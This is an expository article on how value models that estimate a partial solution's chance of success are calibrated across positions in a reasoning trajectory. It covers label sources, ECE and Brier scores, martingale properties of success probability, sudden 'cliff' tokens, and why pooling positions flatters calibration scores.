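# Calibration of value estimates by position in a reasoning trajectory

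## What is a value estimate for an unfinished solution, and when is it calibrated?

A value model is a machine-learning model that takes an unfinished solution to a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and estimates the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. A large language model writes the solution piece by piece, and a program can check the result by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the finished code on tests. Developers use value estimates to choose which partial solutions to continue, to decide how much more computation to use on a problem, and to work out during training which steps contributed to a correct answer.

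A set of estimates is calibrated when the probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), for example, about 80% of the responses with a reward of 0.8 should be correct. For an unfinished solution, a value model makes an estimate at every point along the way, and the estimates can be good at some points and poor at others. *Position* therefore matters a good deal. It means how far into a solution the estimate falls, measured in steps, in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or as a fraction of the full length.

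### One problem in four steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use a small algebra problem to show how people grade reasoning. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? In four steps, a solution goes:

1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
2. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 6x − 14.
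4. So x = 14.

A *prefix* is the problem together with the part of the solution written so far. For example, the problem plus steps 1 and 2 is a prefix, and the shortest prefix is the problem alone. The *generator* is the model that wrote the steps. To estimate how promising a prefix is, we give it to a language model, the *completer*, which writes the rest. Each continuation to a final answer is a *rollout*. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is unusually easy with text, because feeding the partial solution back in restores the exact state, which few reinforcement-learning environments allow.

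The completer picks its words partly at random, so some rollouts will reach 14 and others will not. The *success probability* of a prefix h, also called its true value, is

$$V(h) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{prefix } h, \text{ completer}).$$

"Correct" means only that the checker accepts the final answer, so a lucky guess counts. Before any steps are written, V is the problem's *base rate*. With invented numbers, the completer might solve the fraction problem 70% of the time from scratch, 90% from the end of step 2 and 98% from the end of step 3.

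V can't be observed directly, but if K out of N rollouts succeed, K/N estimates it with a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/N). At V = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 for eight rollouts and 0.125 for sixteen, which are typical numbers of rollouts. Because of this error, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, object to training a model on K/N as if it were the true value. They instead train their model to give high probability to the observed count.

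The definition of a value estimate has to specify the completer, the model that will finish the solution. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, ran six language models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Starting from the bare problem, a Llama model with one billion parameters succeeded 23% of the time and a Qwen math model with seven billion succeeded 80% of the time. These base rates are averages over the same 500 prefixes, so a value model that sees only the text, with no information about the completer, cannot be right about both models. The simplest case is the *on-policy* prefix, where the same model with the same settings writes the prefix and completes it.

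### Three things a step score may mean

Suppose a model assigns 0.9 to step 3. This could be the probability that the step is valid (it follows from what comes before it), that the solution contains no error so far, or that the completer will reach 14. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) gives all three: a probability for each step, the product of those probabilities for the partial solution, and an expectation over how the completer will finish. The term "process reward model" obscures the difference because, according to a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the literature uses it both for models that judge whether steps are correct and for models that behave like value functions.

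The fraction problem shows how these meanings can differ. Suppose a solver squares both sides after step 2 and gets x²/(3x − 7)² = 4/25. The step is valid and the solution is still free of errors, but the new equation leads to 11x² − 168x + 196 = 0. Its roots are 14 and 14/11, and the second root makes the original fraction −2/5. A completer that is weak at quadratics, or that forgets to test its roots, will often fail from here. A completer with a tight length limit may have no chance of reaching the answer.

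Lightman and colleagues let human labelers mark a step "neutral" if it was a poor suggestion but technically valid. In the first phase of the project, solutions were built up from approved steps, including neutral ones. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made very little progress.

Suppose a solver forgets to double the 7 and writes step 3 as 5x = 6x − 7, which gives x = 7 and the fraction 7/14, or one half. A completer that checks its answer will notice the error and fix it, so the success probability may drop to 0.6 and then climb to nearly 1 once the correction is written. The "no error so far" score cannot rise again after an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition by counting any extension of a prefix that contains an error as erroneous too. Its main text leaves self-correction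 aside, which keeps the definition simple, but a model that often backtracks will produce many prefixes that contain an error and still have a high chance of success.

Even whether a step is valid depends on a convention. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes labels that mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating the first error in a solution, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. In the human annotation for *AutoPRM* (2024), a step is a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect or if the correct solution can't be reached without revising that step. The second condition depends partly on what can follow the step.

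The choice of meaning affects results. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once by asking a large language model to judge each step. On ProcessBench, where the score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, the model trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5 and the one trained on rollout labels scored 40.1. When the task was to pick the best of eight complete answers, the rollout-trained model did slightly better, at 65.9% against 65.3%. I would not rely on that small gap alone, but its direction is what one would expect if the two models had learned different quantities.

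*SCAN* (2025) describes the same divergence as noise. It argues that a model trained on rollouts learns only how likely the completer is to succeed, and that the completer's mistakes cause steps to be mislabeled. This is a fair objection if the goal is to find errors, but a forecast of the completer's success should reflect those mistakes.

Only the success probability can be checked as a forecast of success. Step 3 is either valid or invalid once it is written, so its validity score can be compared with human verdicts but should not be judged by final answers. A perfect judge of validity would give the squaring step a 1, which would look badly overconfident if compared with the share of solutions that reach a correct answer.

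*From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) defines a related quantity, the *gain* of a prefix, as the success probability with the prefix minus the success probability without it. A prefix of a solution to an easy problem can have a high value but no gain.

### Where value models get their labels

The oldest method here uses only final answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a verifier to predict that mark after every token. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome model the same way but ranked solutions using only its prediction at the last token. The predictions at earlier tokens are also value estimates, and they require no extra training.

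It may seem odd that one can copy the final verdict onto step 1 and get a sensible target. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Fix a prefix h and let Y be 1 if the solution succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model that predicts v for this prefix has an expected squared error of

$$E[(v - Y)^2] = (v - V(h))^2 + V(h)(1 - V(h)),$$

which is smallest at v = V(h). Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove the corresponding claim for outcome models. The completer in this V is whichever model finished the training solutions, normally the generator itself.

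The same fact applies to a critic, the value model that a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains alongside the model whose solutions it scores. The critic's target at every prefix is the final reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) and *Start Classifying* (2026) both explain that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the ideal critic outputs the probability of success. This assumes the usual setting, in which later rewards count as much as earlier ones. A critic has the added difficulty that its target changes during training, because each update changes the completer.

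The algebra describes the best possible prediction, but a trained network can be much less accurate. Long prefixes rarely occur twice in the training data, so each one is typically labeled with a single success or failure, and the network has to generalize from similar prefixes. Chen and colleagues consider outcome labels less accurate than rollout labels for this purpose, but think they require less compute.

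Using rollouts to train process reward models gives better labels but takes more compute. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a completer finish each partial solution eight times and defined two labels from the results. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. They trained on the hard label for convenience.

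For calibration this choice matters a great deal. The soft label averages out to V. The hard label averages out to the chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds:

$$P(\text{hard label} = 1) = 1 - (1 - V)^N.$$

With eight rollouts, a prefix with V = 0.1 gets a hard label of 1 about 57% of the time, and a prefix with V = 0.3 about 94% of the time. A model that learned these labels perfectly would overestimate success nearly everywhere. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend hard labels, which they found worked better than soft ones after they had filtered their data. Their goal was to find wrong steps, and one success in eight is decent evidence that a step was fine.

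Park and colleagues found that process reward models often overestimate the chance of success. The main model they tested was one that Zhang's team had trained on filtered hard labels, so some of the overestimation probably reflects what that model was trained to predict. It is still an error for anyone who uses the score as a probability.

### Scoring ten predictions

Formally, a value model is calibrated on a set of prefixes if, for every score p that it gives out,

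$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{score} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a group of prefixes, so a model can give 0.5 to one prefix with V = 0.9 and another with V = 0.1 and be calibrated on the pair. It is also defined for a particular set of prefixes and a particular completer, and changing either can make the model miscalibrated.

The table below has ten invented predictions for prefixes of ten different problems, each with the outcome of one rollout.

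| Prefix | Predicted probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| E | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| F | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| G | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| H | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| I | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| J | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the n predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed success rate, weighting each bin by its size:

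$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|.$$

Here the bins are the three distinct scores. The four predictions of 0.9 came true 75% of the time, the two of 0.5 half the time, and the four of 0.2 a quarter of the time, so ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Ten predictions are far too few to conclude anything. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, at least one of four predictions of 0.9 would fail about a third of the time.

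The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The last column adds up to 2.10, so the Brier score is 0.21. Lower is better.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one success and one failure at random, and bet that the success has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

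$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^{+} = p^{-}),$$

where p⁺ is the score of the success and p⁻ that of the failure. The table has five successes and five failures, hence 25 pairs, and the bet wins 18.5 of them, so AUROC is 0.74. A coin flip would get 0.5. Since only the order counts, any rescaling that preserves the order leaves AUROC alone.

### Calibration error and remaining uncertainty

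The Brier score mixes two things, and it helps to separate them. Write c for the observed success rate among all predictions that share the same score p. Then

$$E[(p - Y)^2] = E[(p - c)^2] + E[c(1 - c)].$$

To see why, write p − Y as (p − c) + (c − Y) and square it. The cross term vanishes, because among predictions with the same score Y averages exactly c. The first part is *calibration error*, the squared gap between what the scores promise and what happens. The second is *remaining uncertainty*, the spread of outcomes among prefixes that got the same score. In the table they are 0.01 and 0.20. (The split is exact when each bin holds a single score and approximate when a bin lumps nearby scores together.)

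Remaining uncertainty can come from chance in the outcomes or from a model's failure to distinguish prefixes with different values. Suppose a model scores two prefixes at 0.5. The remaining uncertainty is 0.25 whether both prefixes have V = 0.5 or one has V = 1 and the other V = 0, so the split does not separate the two sources. A better model could remove all of the uncertainty in the second case but none in the first, where each outcome is a coin flip. Because of remaining uncertainty, a perfectly calibrated model usually has a Brier score above zero, as Park and colleagues note. They compute their own Brier scores against the success rate over many rollouts, which averages away most of the chance variation. Their scores are therefore lower than scores against single outcomes, and the two are not comparable.

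Here are the ten predictions again, next to three altered versions.

| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | Calibration error | Remaining uncertainty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Corrected to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| All divided by ten | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

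Dividing every estimate by ten ruins the calibration but doesn't change the ranking. The last row is more troublesome because half of the ten rollouts succeeded, so a model that always answers 0.5, whatever the prefix, is perfectly calibrated and has a lower ECE than the original model. *CALIBER* (2026) warns about this for confidence scores in general. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proves a version for forecasts made along a trajectory, with an example in which a constant 0.5 has the same ECE as the true probabilities. The Brier score does separate them. A constant forecast at base rate b has a Brier score of b(1 − b), or 0.25 on an evenly split set, and any calibrated model whose estimates vary between prefixes will score lower.

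A predictor that outputs each problem's base rate and ignores the solution is harder to detect than the constant predictor. Suppose half the problems have a base rate of 0.9 and half have a base rate of 0.1. This predictor is calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.90. It also stays calibrated at every position, provided that every on-policy solution contributes one prefix there and its own ending supplies the outcome, because the same solutions are then counted as successes at every position. Comparing positions reveals the flaw, since the predictor's Brier score never improves between the first step and the last, while the true chance of success moves toward zero or one.

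## How does the chance of success change between the first step and the last?

Before a solution begins, the success probability V equals the problem's base rate, and after the final answer it is 1 or 0. In between, V can change very differently from one solution to the next. But when the same model writes and completes the prefixes, making them on-policy, basic probability theory limits how V can change.

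### The average stays where it is

In the fraction problem, the completer succeeds 70% of the time from scratch and 90% of the time from the end of step 2. The chance of success from scratch is the average of the chances after each possible opening, weighted by how often the completer writes that opening. If it writes those two good steps in three quarters of its solutions, the remaining quarter must succeed 10% of the time on average, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

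The same holds at every position. Write h_t for the prefix at position t, V_t for its value and a for a possible next token. Then

$$E[V_{t+1}\mid h_t] = \sum_a P(a\mid h_t)\,V(h_t,a) = V_t.$$

A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. If a prefix has V = 0.7, the next line may raise or lower V, but the average change is zero.

It is natural to expect a solution to look more promising the longer it runs, and this is true on average of solutions that end well. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, prove that V rises on average over correct solutions. One way to see it is with Bayes' rule. Among continuations that succeed, token a has probability P(a | h_t)V(h_t, a)/V_t, so

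$$E[V_{t+1}\mid h_t,\text{success}] = \frac{E[V_{t+1}^2\mid h_t]}{V_t} = V_t + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_{t+1}\mid h_t)}{V_t}.$$

In the fraction problem, the average value after two steps is 0.87 for solutions that will succeed and 0.30 for solutions that will fail. The average of these two values, weighted 70 to 30, is still 0.70.

The martingale property requires the completer to work under the same constraints as the generator, including the length limit. Bachmann and colleagues allow 32,000 tokens and subtract the length of the prefix before each rollout, so that V does not rise just because the completer has extra tokens. The property also generally fails if a model other than the completer wrote the prefix, because the average is then taken over the wrong probabilities.

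The position also has to be recognizable without looking ahead. "After 200 tokens" works if finished solutions keep their final value of 0 or 1, but "halfway through" doesn't, because the full length may depend on how the solution turns out. For example, a model might reach V = 0.5 after one step, then either write the right answer in the next step or take nine wrong steps. Its successful solutions are two steps long and have V = 0.5 at the midpoint, while its failed ones are ten steps long and have V = 0 there. The average midpoint value is 0.25, although half of all solutions succeed.

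### Uncertainty falls on average

Let Y again be the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The squaring argument that split the Brier score in two also splits the variance of Y:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(V_t) + E[V_t(1-V_t)].$$

The left side is the same at every position. On the right, the first term measures how much V_t varies across prefixes, and the second measures how much the outcome still depends on chance after the prefix. The second term is also the Brier score of a model that outputs V_t exactly, which is the best score any value model can reach at position t.

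For the earlier pair of problem types, with base rates of 0.9 and 0.1, Var(Y) is 0.25. Before any solution begins, 0.16 of this is variation between problems and 0.09 is chance. The predictor that knows only the base rates had a Brier score of 0.09, which equals the chance part, so no model can beat it at the start.

Because the average change in V is zero, the same squaring trick works from one position to the next:

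$$\mathrm{Var}(V_{t+1}) = \mathrm{Var}(V_t) + E[(V_{t+1}-V_t)^2].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the variance of V never shrinks and the best attainable Brier score never rises. Combining the two equations gives

$$E[(V_{t+1}-V_t)^2] = E[V_t(1-V_t)] - E[V_{t+1}(1-V_{t+1})].$$

The expected squared movement of V equals the drop in the best attainable Brier score. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) prove this equality in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* for the beliefs of any Bayesian observer, meaning one who updates on evidence by the rules of probability. They note that Mertens and Zamir mentioned a version of it in a 1977 footnote.

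For a small example, let V start at 0.3, move to 0.6 or 0 with equal chance, and then resolve.

| Position | Possible values of V | Variance of V | Best Brier score | Expected squared movement since the previous position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | – |
| Middle | 0.6 or 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| End | 1 or 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 |

The first move takes V from 0.3 to either 0 or 0.6, a change of 0.3 whose square is 0.09. If V falls to 0, it cannot move again. If it reaches 0.6, the second move raises it by 0.4 with probability 0.6 or lowers it by 0.6 with probability 0.4, so the expected squared change is 0.24. Only half of the solutions reach 0.6, so the second move contributes 0.12 on average. The expected total is 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21, which equals 0.3 × 0.7.

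For any base rate b, the squared changes in a calibrated estimate have an expected total of b(1 − b), however many steps the solution takes, but the estimate can follow different paths. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who wins an election only by avoiding a gaffe on every remaining day. With three days left and an even chance of a gaffe each day, an observer's belief in a win climbs from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2 to 1, or drops to 0 at the first gaffe. In a long calculation where any line may contain a fatal error, the chance of success changes in much the same way, rising slowly while the lines are correct and dropping suddenly at a fatal error.

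All of this is true on average, but a single solution can become more uncertain as it goes on, for example when V falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

The equality also makes it possible to detect bad forecasts before checking them against outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin found that geopolitical forecasts from more than three thousand people moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could account for. A value model whose estimates keep swinging without settling would fail the same test.

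### What a single token can do

Bayes' rule also gives the effect of each token. It is simplest in terms of odds, V/(1 − V), or their logarithm:

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + \log\frac{P(a_t\mid h_t,\text{success})}{P(a_t\mid h_t,\text{failure})}.$$

Each new token changes the log-odds of success by the log of a ratio, which is the token's probability given the prefix in solutions that succeed, divided by the same probability in solutions that fail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *TPPO* and use it to design a critic that adds up one learned increment per token. The identity holds for the true values, but the learned increments are not guaranteed to match the true ones.

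The same calculation works for whole steps. In the fraction problem, the good opening appears in 96% of successful solutions and 25% of failed ones, a ratio of about 3.86. Multiplying the odds of success by this ratio raises them from 7:3 to 9:1, which raises V from 0.7 to 0.9. A token that is equally common in successes and failures does not change V. The same evidence changes V much less when V is near 0 or 1. For example, a ratio of four raises V from 0.5 to 0.8, but from 0.02 to only about 0.075.

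There is a further limit that turns out to be useful for reading experiments. Suppose the model writes a certain token with probability p, and let V′ be the average value after the alternatives. Since V_t is the average over all of them,

$$V_t - V_{t+1} = (1-p)(V' - V_{t+1}) \le 1-p.$$

A token can lower V by at most the probability that the model would have written something else. If a model has a 99% chance of writing a wrong digit at a given position, V is already low before the digit appears.

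### Solutions that are settled from the start

For many problems, the base rate is already close to 0 or 1, so there is little uncertainty about the outcome left to resolve. This differs from the usual picture, in which V starts somewhere in the middle and drifts toward 0 or 1. With a base rate of 0.02 or 0.98, the expected squared movement of V over the entire solution is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a base rate of one half.

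Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that a large share of partial solutions have a chance of success very close to 0 or 1. They took 64 training problems and sampled eight solutions to each at five stages of reinforcement learning, for each of two kinds of critic. They then ran 128 rollouts from each of nine points in every solution, spaced between 10% and 90% of its length. Depending on the stage and the critic, 27.5% to 52.5% of neighboring points tied, meaning that they had exactly the same measured success rate. If the chance of success were near 0.5 at both points, they would tie only about 5% of the time. In the runs with a standard critic, ties rose from 32.5% of pairs after 100 updates to 51.4% after 500. The model had trained on these problems, so its chance of success might be less extreme on new ones.

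*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case at the low end. V stayed below 0.05 from start to finish in each of 30 failed solutions that a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote for problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition.

### Solutions that stay open until the answer

V may still be far from its final value just before the answer appears. Bachmann and colleagues looked for *late spikes*, where V stays close to zero for almost the whole solution and then rises sharply. They estimated V with 128 rollouts at each point and kept only correct solutions to problems that the model does not always solve. The table gives the range across models and the share of solutions in which V rose without a marked fall.

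| Problems | Models | Late spike | No marked fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6 | 0–20% | 15–45% |
| MATH-500 | 6 | 0.9–1.8% | 30–45% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 3 | 0–0.4% | 42–73% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 2 | 18–19% | 21–26% |

Late spikes were usually guesses. In one AIME solution, a small Qwen model reasoned at length without raising V, then gave 80 as a likely answer, which was correct, while writing that its reasoning did not support it. On GPQA-Diamond, where a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time, late spikes were still common after the researchers raised the cutoff for a low value from 5% to 25%.

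A value model may be well calibrated even if it gives a solution a score of 0.03 just before the answer and the solution then succeeds.

The outcome can also remain uncertain until late in a solution because the model finds the last part hard. Bachmann and colleagues show an example in which a small Qwen model solves a problem about walking speeds. The model sets up two equations and solves for the speed, which a person would consider most of the work, but V hardly changes. V rises when the model substitutes the speed back to find the remaining time, apparently because its other attempts tend to fail at that step.

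The last few characters of a response can determine the answer to a multiple-choice question. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman et al., 2024) describes a physics question on which GPT-3.5's final answer remained uncertain until the model wrote the first digit of its result. The model assigned 54% probability to 9, which led to the answer 9.8, and 29% to 8, which led to 8.9.

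### Jumps, and noise that looks like jumps

Much of the research on how V moves between these ends focuses on sudden changes. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, uses the term *pivotal tokens* for tokens that sharply change the success probability. It uses binary search to find them, which saves rollouts but finds every pivotal token only if V moves in nearly one direction throughout. For example, the search can miss a fall followed by a recovery.

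Resampling at every token avoids this problem. Bigelow and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each token, they took every alternative with at least 5% probability, sampled 30 continuations, and looked for abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers. They found at least one abrupt change in 27% of solutions to grade-school word problems (GSM8k) and 43% of solutions to exam questions (MMLU). In most of the other solutions, the model stayed confident in a single answer throughout.

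One example is a question about an American actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model began to write "Mia Sara". Nearly all continuations then ended with the wrong name. These curves follow the answer, so they can show changes that V would miss, such as a switch from one wrong answer to another, which leaves V at zero.

A curve estimated from thirty continuations is noisy. In *Forking Fast* (2026), Bigelow, Zur and colleagues used 200 continuations for each likely token on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 on two questions. They tested two models with eight billion parameters, resampling one at every token and the other at every sentence. With this many samples, most of the noise disappeared. The distribution of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches and changed abruptly at a few points. Disagreement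 between repeated estimates shrank in proportion to the sample size raised to the power −0.49, almost exactly the −0.5 expected from sampling error alone. The solutions they followed always took the most likely token, while the continuations were sampled at random, so the paths were not strictly on-policy and V could drift along them.

Noise can make V seem to change much more than it does. Suppose V stays at 0.5 for 500 tokens, and someone estimates it with 64 fresh rollouts after each token. The squared changes in the estimates will add up to about 3.9, whereas the expected total of the true squared changes in V over a complete solution is at most 0.25.

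This casts some doubt on the low shares of steady solutions in the table above. Bachmann and colleagues' theorem is about the average over correct solutions and allows V to fall along any one of them, although they present the erratic curves as going against it. Noise can also make a steady solution look unsteady. Ko and colleagues count a solution as steady if V never drops by more than 0.1 between consecutive points. With 128 rollouts per point and V near 0.5, chance alone produces a larger drop about once in 18 comparisons, so the probability of at least one false drop in twenty comparisons is roughly two in three.

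Some of the swings are surely real. In one solution that Bachmann and colleagues examined with 256 rollouts per point, V fell sharply when the model tried a valid inequality that was too weak for the problem. V recovered when the model identified a symmetry and found the root of a cubic equation.

Ko and colleagues ran the largest search for sudden drops. They had seven models each write one solution to each of 230 math problems, then ran 64 rollouts after every token, which took more than 4,000 GPU-hours. They call a token a *cliff* if V falls by more than 0.1 plus an allowance for sampling error, which in practice means a measured drop of at least 0.18. The 1,610 solutions contained 709 cliffs, all in 358 of them, so more than three quarters of the solutions had none. Only about 80 of the cliffs were drops of more than 0.5.

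In one example, a Llama model factoring 1,092 wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged, and most continuations from there went wrong. To test whether such drops in success, or cliffs, were due to chance, the researchers sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each failed solution. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school problems, 60% of the new continuations succeeded from before the cliff and 23% from after it.

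Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 32.4% still reached the correct answer. On one AIME problem, V fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then climbed to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

Not all 709 cliffs can be real, however. By the percentages Ko and colleagues report, about 200 of them are at tokens the model wrote with more than 99% probability. Such a token can lower V by at most 0.01, so if the rollouts used the same settings as the original solutions, those 200 drops must be sampling noise. Noise can trigger the test, and will do so about once in a solution that stays at V = 0.5 for 300 tokens.

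The paper treats these "deterministic cliffs" as a separate type of failure. Training models to avoid cliff tokens helped least when the tokens were deterministic, which the paper attributes to how strongly the models already prefer those tokens. A simpler explanation is that many of those tokens did no harm.

Other experiments resample sentence by sentence to find which parts of the reasoning matter. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that in two reasoning models, sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty shift the final answers more than sentences that calculate or recall facts. This fits with the limit on single tokens, because the model would have written a routine calculation in nearly every rollout anyway.

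Calculations can be necessary even when they barely change V. Bachmann and colleagues point out that V can stay flat across a long multiplication that the model does reliably but cannot skip. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when researchers remove a sentence and let the model continue, the model often expresses the same idea later. V already includes the chance that this will happen, so removing the sentence once may barely change V even if the solution depends on the idea.

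## Why does pooling positions flatter calibration scores?

Researchers often test a value model on prefixes from every part of a solution and then compute one *pooled* score for all of them. Park and colleagues, for example, report one ECE and one Brier score for each language model on each problem set. To compute *stratified* scores, researchers divide the prefixes by position into groups, or strata, and score each group separately.

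A pooled score can look good even if the estimates at some positions are poor. Overestimates at one position can cancel underestimates at another, large errors at a few positions can have little effect on the average, and accurate estimates near the end of a solution can make up for uninformative ones near the beginning.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a value model gives a score of 0.7 to each of 100 early prefixes and 100 late prefixes, and 60 of the early ones and 80 of the late ones succeed. The model overestimates success early and underestimates it late, with an ECE of 0.1 at each position. But 140 of the 200 prefixes succeed overall, which is exactly 70%, so the pooled ECE is zero.

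These numbers are consistent with the martingale property if the model also gives other scores. Under that property, on-policy solutions have the same average success rate at every position. In the table below, half of the prefixes at each position get 0.7 and the other half get 0.3, and the overall success rate is 50% both early and late.

| Score | Early success rate | Late success rate | Pooled success rate |
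|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 30% |

Training can produce this kind of cancellation. Suppose a model can tell promising prefixes from unpromising ones but takes no account of position. If developers train it to minimize squared error over the whole pool, its best scores are the pooled success rates, 0.7 for promising prefixes and 0.3 for unpromising ones. These scores bring the pooled ECE to zero but leave an error of 0.1 at both positions.

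Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, show the same effect in real data. They trained a neural network to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The network was overconfident at every age, with an ECE of 20.67%. A standard correction, which adjusts each score using only the score itself, cut the ECE to 1.65%. The average error by age was still 9.59%, because the corrected network was overconfident about people between 35 and 65 and underconfident about everyone else. Fitting separate corrections for different age ranges cut the error by age to 2.11% and left the ECE about the same.

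Kelly and Smyth calculate the error at each age by comparing the average score with the actual accuracy. The same comparison by position would miss the errors in the table above, because the average score and the success rate are both 50% at each position. Finding those errors requires separating high scores from low ones within each position, as a full ECE does.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, make that finer comparison for classifiers, grouping predictions by predicted class. In their example, a classifier reports 60% confidence whenever it predicts either of two diagnoses. One is right 20% of the time and the other is always right. If the two predictions are equally common, the pooled ECE is 0, but the ECE computed separately for each diagnosis and then averaged is 0.4. A guarantee that holds only on average over all diseases doesn't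 help a patient who has been told she has a 60% chance of one particular disease.

They found a milder version in a network that classifies small photographs. For predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy, but it was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Across four networks, the ECE calculated separately by class was often two to three times the pooled ECE. Some of that gap is probably noise, since nearly 92% of the first network's predictions had confidence above 0.9, which leaves few images per class at lower confidence.

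Cancellation can also rank models incorrectly. A model that overestimates by 0.05 at every position has a pooled ECE of 0.05, so it looks worse than the model in the table, which has a pooled ECE of zero but errors twice as large at each position.

### Why the pooled ECE can't exceed the stratified average

Take any set of n prefixes, and let stratum s contain n_s of them. For each stratum s and bin b, add up the differences between prediction and outcome:

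$$D_{sb} = \sum_{i \in s,\, b} (p_i - y_i).$$

A bin's size times the gap between its mean prediction and its success rate equals the absolute value of this sum. The ECE of one stratum and the pooled ECE are therefore

$$\mathrm{ECE}_s = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_b |D_{sb}|, \qquad \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b \Big|\sum_s D_{sb}\Big|.$$

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Hence

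$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_b\sum_s |D_{sb}| = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\,\mathrm{ECE}_s.$$

The right-hand side is the average of the strata's ECEs, weighted by stratum size. Gupta and Ramdas prove the corresponding result for predicted classes. Since an average can't exceed the largest value in it, at least one position has an ECE at least as high as the pooled ECE.

The two sides are equal if no bin mixes overestimates from one stratum with underestimates from another. Kelly and Smyth prove a similar result for their measure. Before correction, their income network was overconfident at every age, so its ECE and its error by age were both 20.67%.

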